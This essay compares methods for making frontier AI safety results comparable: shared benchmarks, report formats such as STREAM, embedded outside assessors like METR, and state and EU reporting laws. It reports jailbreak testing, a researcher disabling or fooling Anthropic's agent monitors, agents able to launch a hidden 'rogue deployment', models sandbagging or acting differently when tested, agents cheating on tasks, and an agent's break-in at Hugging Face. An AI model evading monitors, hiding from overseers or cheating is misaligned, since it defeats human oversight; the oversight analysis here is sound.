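Supporters of common tests and report formats think safety results will become comparable only if AI companies run the same tests or report their own tests in the same way. A common test gives every model the same tasks and scores the answers by the same rules. Companies that use a common format keep their own tests but report the same details about each one, such as the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on.

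Common tests and common report formats solve different problems. If the hypothetical developers Alder and Birch ran the same attack test on their models, a reader could rank the models on it. If they shared only a report format, the reader would know that they had counted attempts differently but might still be unable to tell which model is safer. However, a common format works for almost any test, including tests of in-house models that outsiders cannot access.

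### How AILuminate and HELM Safety work

AILuminate is a family of safety tests from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Its working group includes academics, civil society representatives and technical experts from companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

The main test covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation. MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts in each language. It publishes half for practice and keeps the other half secret for the official test. Each prompt is a single request, and the system responds once. A group of AI models tuned for this task classifies each response as breaking the rules or not. MLCommons converts the share of violating responses into a grade, mostly by comparing it with the share from a reference system.

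| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of responses |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference system |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

These grades are broad. On the scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, "Good" covers systems with 7.7% to 23.1% violating responses, so one system could fail three times as often as another and get the same grade.

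Developers were reporting narrow sets of tests that they had chosen themselves, so Stanford researchers built *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), mostly from existing tests. It combines five public benchmarks, with prompts written by different research groups. One team ran all 24 models on them.

HELM Safety uses five benchmarks, which cover social bias, self-harm and abuse, harassment and misinformation, hostile conversations, and the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. It reports a mean score between 0 and 1. The last benchmark, XSTest, checks for excessive refusal, because a model that refused every request would look very safe on most tests of harmful requests.

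Neither test separates today's leading models well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety. The models it names with AILuminate grades are older ones, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, which both received "Very Good" with external safety filters in place. Stanford HAI cautions against comparing those grades with the grades of models that ran without filters.

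### Results under attack

Ordinary requests show little about how well a model resists deliberate misuse. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a second test that applies standard jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Some use role-play, and others misdirect the model or put the request in code. The same evaluator judges the answers with and without the jailbreaks, so the difference between the two scores should come from the jailbreaks.

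MLCommons tried a draft of this test on 39 text systems. Under attack, 35 received a lower grade than in normal use, and none did better than "Good". Six fell by two grades, including five that went from "Good" to "Poor". However, MLCommons withheld the systems' names, so a hospital could learn that jailbreaks usually lower a system's grade but not which product resists them best. The draft covers only single requests in English, and MLCommons warns that the evaluator makes too many errors for high-stakes decisions.

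Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does name models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, writes its own benchmarks, keeps the questions private and runs new models on them. It published these results in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons: success per attack | Biological weapons: success per attack | Agent cheated on an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
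| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

*Results from Gray Swan. Lower is better.*

A reader can compare these figures directly, which is rarely possible with figures from companies' own reports. An attack seeking help with chemical weapons was about four times as likely to work on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra. But the reader has to trust Gray Swan, because outsiders can't inspect the private questions.

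On 3 December 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published results from a test of 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. ifeng's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026) reports that Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each one five times per model, without internet access. Other AI models graded the results. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small complied in 3.6% of runs, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

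Over five runs, M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. The conversion formula for Alder and Birch, which treats attempts as independent, would have predicted about 95%. A common test would make this conversion unnecessary. Arena also found that in 29.5% of cases a model refused only after it had started to act. A grader who read just the final answer would have counted those cases as safe.

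Even a common test may not examine the same kind of system for every company. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines five tests. The organisation tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to measure what a motivated attacker could get from each model, but it does not show how the models would compare if a customer added the same filters to all of them.

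Other groups are building common tests too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models' safeguards under identical conditions and found a wide spread in results. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that China has started a state-led benchmark. None of these has become the accepted standard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is still "no agreed way to judge" whether these safeguards work or how they compare.

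### Evaluation Cards

Common report formats leave the choice of tests to the company. The broadest proposal for such a format is *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026). It reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and groups what a report should contain by the stages of a test.

| Stage | What a full report covers |
|---|---|
| Design | The test's goals, what it measures, why it is valid, the types of task, and ethics |
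| Before the test | The protocol, scoring rules, held-back questions, pilot runs and baselines, and checks for gaming or for test questions in the training data |
| During the test | Run logs, settings, safeguards, and differences between runs |
| Afterwards | Access to the data, later use and maintenance |
| Publication | Results, process, and what others need to repeat the test |

The researchers built a public tool that fills in 28 fields from existing sources, because they expected evaluators to resist another long form. It traces each score to a specific benchmark, subset and scoring rule, so that two scores labelled "MATH" do not pass for the same measurement when they come from different sets of problems. The tool then gives readers four signals:

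- **Reproducibility:** whether the record includes the settings needed to run the test again, such as the limit on the length of answers.
- **Completeness:** how many of the 28 fields have an entry.
- **Provenance:** whether the developer or an independent party reported the score, and which risks the benchmark carries.
- **Comparability:** whether scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5%, and which settings differed.

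The tool covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but it cannot supply details nobody published. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. They do not grade developers, but they hope that making the gaps visible will encourage fuller reports.

Thirty organisations have contributed results. The team is working to integrate the cards with Hugging Face and is in contact with the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies. This gives the cards a wide reach but does not commit any developer to filling the gaps.

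### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a narrower and more demanding report format for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and some of the criteria are alternatives for different kinds of test.

| Group | What the company should report |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would indicate or rule it out, and a sample question and answer |
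| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the scoring method, quality checks, and who or what graded the answers and how reliably |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in use, and how testers drew out its abilities |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts scored, who they were and how they took the test, or another point of comparison |
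| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence, what would disprove it, forecasts, the time allowed for review before release, and notable disagreements |

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly. No report met any of the other seven, which included giving a sample question and full details of elicitation.

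Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the same virology test but reported the results differently. Google gave the uncertainty in its score but not how human experts did, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' results but not the uncertainty. OpenAI used an easier version in which each question had one right answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's creator, SecureBio, required models to pick out every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could therefore have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier version may have failed to show the improvement.

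McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts, including some from frontier developers, but no developer appears to have publicly adopted STREAM. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a thorough description of a poor test.

### A common report on in-house models

Neither format was designed for the risks of models that companies use only in-house. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposed a single report that would suit California's law, New York's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The report covers two threats, an AI model that takes harmful actions on its own and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. For each threat, the company gives evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

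| Threat | Means: the ability to cause harm | Motive: the inclination to do so | Opportunity: the chance to do so undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acting on its own | Scores in software engineering and AI research, contribution to the company's real research, ability to reason covertly | Behaviour when the model seems to be unwatched, cheating, signs of deception in its inner workings, past misbehaviour | Uses and permissions, monitoring, security tests |
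| Insiders | How much more the model helps than public ones, dangerous abilities, resistance to jailbreaks | Staff vetting, security violations, insider-risk statistics | Number of people at each level of access, logging, defences against manipulation of staff |

A company would report within 14 days if a new in-house model was riskier than its public ones and undermined its earlier safety argument. Otherwise it would report every three months. It would also have to present the strongest arguments against its conclusion and explain any evidence it left out, so that officials could tell whether a missing test was unnecessary or forgotten.

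Some of these entries would be easy to compare, such as how many employees can use a model without its safety filters, but others would not. For example, Delaney and colleagues suggest reporting the share of software tasks a model can complete in the company's own code, a measure they acknowledge needs more work. Alder's code may be simpler than Birch's, which would make their results hard to compare.

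The proposal draws on risk reports that Anthropic and other leading developers already publish. None of the three regimes requires it, and Delaney and colleagues encourage regulators or an industry body to turn it into a standard template.

Common formats could also help readers track a model after release. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), by staff at the software company Red Hat, proposes a "hazard-aware" system card that keeps a running record of safety flaws and fixes. Each flaw would have an identifier, like those used for software vulnerabilities, so customers could check whether two suppliers had fixed the same one. For open-weight models, Chae and colleagues offer a template that also records which earlier models shaped the new one, since a model can inherit its safety behaviour from another.

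### What a completed entry would show

Suppose Alder and Birch each test whether their newest model could help a novice fix failed experiments with viruses. These invented entries use some of STREAM's fields.

| Field | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200, and the model must find every right answer | 200, with one right answer out of five |
| Model | Release version, safeguards off | Release version, safeguards on |
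| Elicitation | Web search, one attempt | No tools, one attempt |
| Score (95% interval) | 41% (34–48%) | 62% (55–69%) |
| Human experts, same questions | 22% | 60% |

Birch's model scored higher, but Alder's may know more about viruses, since it did almost twice as well as the experts and Birch's only matched them. However, Birch left its safeguards on, so its model may have refused questions it could have answered. Readers still cannot rank the models with confidence, but they now know to ask Birch to repeat the test with its safeguards off. A reliable ranking would require both models to take the same test.

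### Gaming, safetywashing and stale tests

Critics of common tests often cite Goodhart's law, and Ema and colleagues advised against simple scores for the Hiroshima reports for the same reason. McCaslin and colleagues point to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and to AI companies that tried several variants of a model to do well on particular capability benchmarks.

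Secret questions make it harder to train a model for the test. MLCommons could also compare a system's results on the public and private halves of AILuminate, since a much better result on the public half would suggest that the developer had done so. A company might also give testers a safer model than its customers get, or the model might behave differently when it detects a test. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) showed that statistical analysis of individual answers can detect a swapped model and simple forms of deliberate underperformance. More sophisticated cheating could still go undetected.

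A company may also get a better safety score without doing any work on safety. A more capable model may, for instance, identify harmful requests more accurately and so score higher on refusing them. Ren and colleagues popularised the term "safetywashing" in 2024 for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. If scores on a safety test are closely correlated with general ability, the test adds little to what a capability ranking already shows.

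A hospital may not mind whether a model's safety score reflects safety work or general ability, because it benefits from a safer model either way. The difference matters more to a regulator who wants to know whether a company's safety work is effective. Testers can help by publishing scores for both safety and ability, as Artificial Analysis does when it plots its safety index against its measure of intelligence. The regulator can then compare models of similar ability.

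Safety tests also overlap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight of them across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences in scores: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. Good scores on all eight tests may therefore be much weaker evidence than eight independent results.

Fixed tests go out of date as models improve and attackers find new methods, and the bunched scores on HELM Safety suggest that it is already out of date. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends pairing fixed tests with refreshed and adversarial ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes requiring companies that rely on a benchmark for legal compliance to disclose when it was last updated and whether anyone had checked training data for its questions. They would not have to reveal the questions in use.

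When a test gets new questions, a score from 2026 may not mean the same as a score from 2027. Testers can solve this by running older models on the new version, if the developers still offer them. That may become cheap, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough for several individual benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%.

### Results that are dangerous to publish

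Common formats call for some details that could help an attacker, such as a sample question about a biological weapon or a full account of how testers elicited the model's capabilities. The designers of these tests and formats mostly keep such sensitive material separate from the score. MLCommons does not publish its attack prompts, and Delaney and colleagues propose putting the evidence on insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators.

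Under STREAM, a company can leave a sensitive detail out of its public report if it gives the detail to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that party. Readers can still make most of the comparison this way. If Alder and Birch both withheld their elicitation methods, the institute could still tell readers whether the methods were equally thorough. But the institute would need enough access and expertise to judge the methods, and enough independence to report that one company's testing was weak.

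## The case for assessment by outsiders

Supporters of outside assessment think readers cannot confidently compare AI companies using the companies' own reports. Even on a well-designed form, a company chooses which tests to run and how to describe the results. Supporters want independent assessors to test the models or check the companies' claims.

Anthropic's August 2026 account of its own research shows how much wording can matter. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version read by the nonprofit evaluator METR. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators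 and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. If a competitor had reported that AI made its research "about twice as fast", readers might have seen a difference between the companies that hardly existed.

Many supporters also want outsiders to see more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model in-house, often long before release. Other risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues that checks on the final version could not have caught the problem behind the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

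### What outsiders can do

Outsiders can do three different jobs, and each makes companies comparable in a different way.

| Job | Question the assessor answers | What it adds to comparability |
|---|---|---|
| Testing several companies | How do their models and safeguards perform under the same conditions? | A common measure, if the assessor publishes results for each company |
| Reviewing a company's own report | Does the evidence support the company's conclusion? | A check on the claim, including evidence the public cannot see |
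| Auditing a company against its rules | Did the company do what it promised? | Confidence that the written rules describe real practice |

Only tests that cover several companies' models can show directly which model is safer. A review or an audit can show that one company's claims deserve more trust than another's. Indices that grade companies from public documents cannot easily show this.

### METR's report on four companies

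METR came closest to a cross-company assessment with its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models in-house. METR studied what the companies' AI agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether safeguards would stop them. Its evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and incidents the companies had reported to it privately.

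METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The report covered whole companies rather than single models at release, so all four disclosures concerned the same kind of unit. But METR's main conclusions describe the companies together. METR had planned from the start to assess each developer and combine the results into a public picture of the industry (METR, 2025). Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, describes a private report for each developer and one public report. This may have made it easier to recruit four competitors, but a hospital cannot use the joint conclusions to choose between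 Google's models and OpenAI's.

METR also looked harder at Anthropic than at the other three companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR researcher spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's in-house agents. The researcher posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR's summary describes no similar exercise at the other companies, so Anthropic could look worse than a competitor whose monitors nobody had attacked.

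OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but each had a commercial interest in the outcome. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that designing such tests "involves an enormous number of degrees of freedom". Two assessors working separately are therefore unlikely to build the same test.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, and gave further evidence when METR asked. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages for this review that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review,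 and answers to more than two dozen questions.

A review that May shows why it helps to judge a conclusion separately from the evidence for it. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. The company had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before fully automating it.

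METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also wrote a second review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

If another company had also described this risk as "very low", readers would have had no reason to treat the two statements differently without the review. Readers of the review would know that Anthropic's statement was probably right but poorly supported, and could ask whether anyone had checked the other company's. However, the review might also make Anthropic look careless beside a company that had published no argument for outsiders to criticise.

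### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

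Anthropic announced the first such team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which created the virology test that several developers use. Both have less access and more limited rights to publish than the METR team.

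The redactions can be extensive. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the gaps are, but they cannot check whether the full evidence would have led them to the same conclusions.

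OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the plans for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish | What the company can redact |
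|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company-wide risk; the November assessment covered the speed of AI research | Its results and conclusions | Non-public information; METR can disclose the effect on its findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from rewards; probably also OpenAI's monitoring | Its findings | Confidential information |
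| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, including questions it could not assess | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce can disclose any meaningful effect on its conclusions |
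| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Lessons and findings as work progresses; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

The terms of an outside assessment affect what readers will learn. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce has six weeks and will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house, but it cannot publish results about that model. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends.

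Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

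Assessments differ in scope across companies, even when the assessor is the same. METR measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, while at OpenAI it will begin by looking for misbehaviour in one training run. A reader with both reports could not tell which company is getting the larger research speedup from AI or which has the worse-behaved models.

### The White House Accord and federal testing

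Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for "four central goals", as Semafor put it (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

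By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

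Companies can apparently keep the promise about auditors in quite different ways. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". An auditor might check the company's records against its rules, while an evaluator might try to make a model misbehave. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. If the other companies hire accounting firms to check their paperwork, all six could meet the deadline without producing comparable findings.

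The minimum standards could help more, as long as all six companies use the same ones. Auditors could then report which companies met each requirement, such as a rule that someone outside the product team must approve a release. These reports would show which companies had better controls, but not whose models were safer.

The federal government could also run common tests itself. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Government testers could then give every model the same tasks before its release. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials were withholding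 information about the scheme, so the public can't tell whether the tests are the same for each company.

Earlier government testing improved safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways around the filters, including jailbreaks that worked on many kinds of request. The companies used these findings to strengthen the filters.

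### Whether different scopes recreate the problem

If each company negotiates its own assessment, outside reports may be no easier to compare than the companies' own. Suppose the hypothetical developer Alder lets an assessor test only its finished model, while Birch also opens its training records. The assessor finds no serious incidents at Alder and three at Birch. Birch may look more dangerous only because it gave the assessor more access.

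Companies considerably influence these scopes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its assessors. The principles include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible if a finding could help an attacker, but two reports with different delays may describe models from different months.

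Supporters can answer that assessors could agree on a core set of questions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers work with METR on the same three topics: past misbehaviour and whether training hides worse problems, whether in-house agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI speeds up research. Charnock and colleagues suggest facts that companies could disclose, such as the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. An assessor could collect that figure from every company and publish a summary if the exact number was too sensitive.

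With a fixed list, assessors may miss dangers that nobody thought to include. OpenAI has often asked outside teams for "open-ended testing" by their own methods, which suits finding unexpected failures. Assessors could run a short set of identical tests for comparison and spend the rest of their time exploring. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

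When assessments differ in scope, readers at least need to know how they differ. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If every assessor did this, readers could see that Alder had withheld its training records.

### Independence and the shortage of assessors

An assessor that depends on a company's permission may hesitate to criticise it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR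 from auditing Anthropic.

METR's record is some evidence that outside assessors can remain independent of the companies they assess. It accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies supply access and computing credits, and it publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence and later received deeper access. But METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, so the episode does not show what would happen if it found a model too dangerous to use. A legal right of access would be a stronger safeguard than a company's goodwill. The audits in the Illinois law would help because a company could not lawfully cancel them after a bad result, though it would still choose and pay the auditor.

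There are also few qualified assessors. METR has run pilot assessments with five developers, gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, and is one of the few bodies with deep access to both Anthropic and OpenAI. This helps comparison because the same people can judge both companies by the same standard. But any blind spot in METR's methods will probably affect both assessments.

Some potential assessors also have close commercial links to the companies. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it examines has a conflict of interest, though the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

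### What audits can and cannot compare

Even a fully independent auditor cannot make two companies' rules alike, and the Illinois audits have the same limit. Readers in California would still learn something new from an audit, since SB 53 does not require one. But a company with weak rules might advertise passing as proof of safety.

Supporters can reply that auditors could publish what they found as well as whether the company passed. An auditor who checks a promise about red-teaming has to find out how many attempts the testers made, how long they worked and which safeguards were on. If Alder's and Birch's auditors both published those details, readers could compare the companies' efforts even if their promises differed. The auditors would need to agree on what counts as an attempt, and the companies would have to allow publication.

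## Where the reporting requirements differ, item by item

By 2028, a large frontier developer that sells its models in the United States and Europe will have to follow SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in Illinois and the EU's AI Act. It may also answer the Hiroshima questionnaire. The three state laws are close copies, so the biggest legal differences are between the states and the EU. The states and the EU define severe harm differently, set different deadlines for reporting incidents and give officials different access to the evidence. None of the five regimes requires developers to report a safety result measured by a common method.

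The table's state entries come from the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act, the Illinois General Assembly's text of its act, and the copy of California's statute in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The other entries come from the AI Act, the Code of Practice, and the OECD's filing rules and form.

| | Hiroshima framework | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Any eligible organisation that volunteers | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | As California | As California | Providers of general-purpose models; severe-risk duties normally apply above 10^25 operations |
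| **Start** | February 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| **Unit** | Mainly the organisation | Company (framework) and model (transparency report) | As California | As California | Company (framework) and model (Model Report) |
| **Risks in scope** | Those the organisation identifies | "Catastrophic risk": over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | As California | As California | "Systemic risk": no minimum toll; four named risks and any others the company identifies |
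| **In-house use** | No separate report | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | As California, but the state must agree to another schedule | As New York | No regular report before release |
| **Routine timing** | Yearly | By release; framework reviewed yearly | As California | As California, plus a yearly audit | Normally by release; updates usually every six months for the most capable models |
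| **Incident deadline** | None | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | As New York | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Readers** | The public | The public; Office of Emergency Services for incidents and in-house use | The public; a state office for incidents and in-house use | The public; the auditor; state officials for incidents and in-house use | The AI Office; the public may see summaries |
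| **Redactions** | The organisation chooses what to include | To protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | As California | As California, but the auditor sees the full text | None for the AI Office unless national security law requires them |
| **Maximum penalty** | Removal from the list of participants | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York, in the engrossed bill | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
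| **Common safety number** | No | No | No | No | No; companies report results from tests they choose |

### Who has to report

All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. The AI Act's threshold is ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, although the company can contest this. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

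Under the state laws, later training counts toward the compute threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds the threshold, so the state laws apply even though the original training run fell short.

The states, unlike the EU, base some reporting requirements on a developer's revenue. They require a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments only from developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a large company can't avoid these requirements by training its models in a small subsidiary. But a start-up could train an equally dangerous model with investors' money and stay below the threshold for years. The states would require it to report only basic facts about the model and any serious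 incidents.

Outsiders may not know which companies have crossed these thresholds, since developers often keep their computing totals secret. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed a disclosure statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts. In New York, failing to file one can cost a developer $1,000 a day. California has no such list, but its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies the definitions cover.

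The Illinois law requires developers to file disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers from January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act gives no separate start date for transparency or incident reports, so those duties also seem to begin in 2027.

### "Catastrophic risk" and "systemic risk"

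The three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Besides setting a minimum toll, it requires that the model do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

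The definition excludes harm from information publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. It also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price, however large, as damage.

The AI Act defines systemic risk without numerical thresholds. The definition covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, either because so many people use the models or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Code of Practice names four risks that every signatory with an advanced model must assess.

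The two definitions give different answers in some cases that most people would call serious.

| Foreseeable event | Catastrophic risk in the three states? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes |
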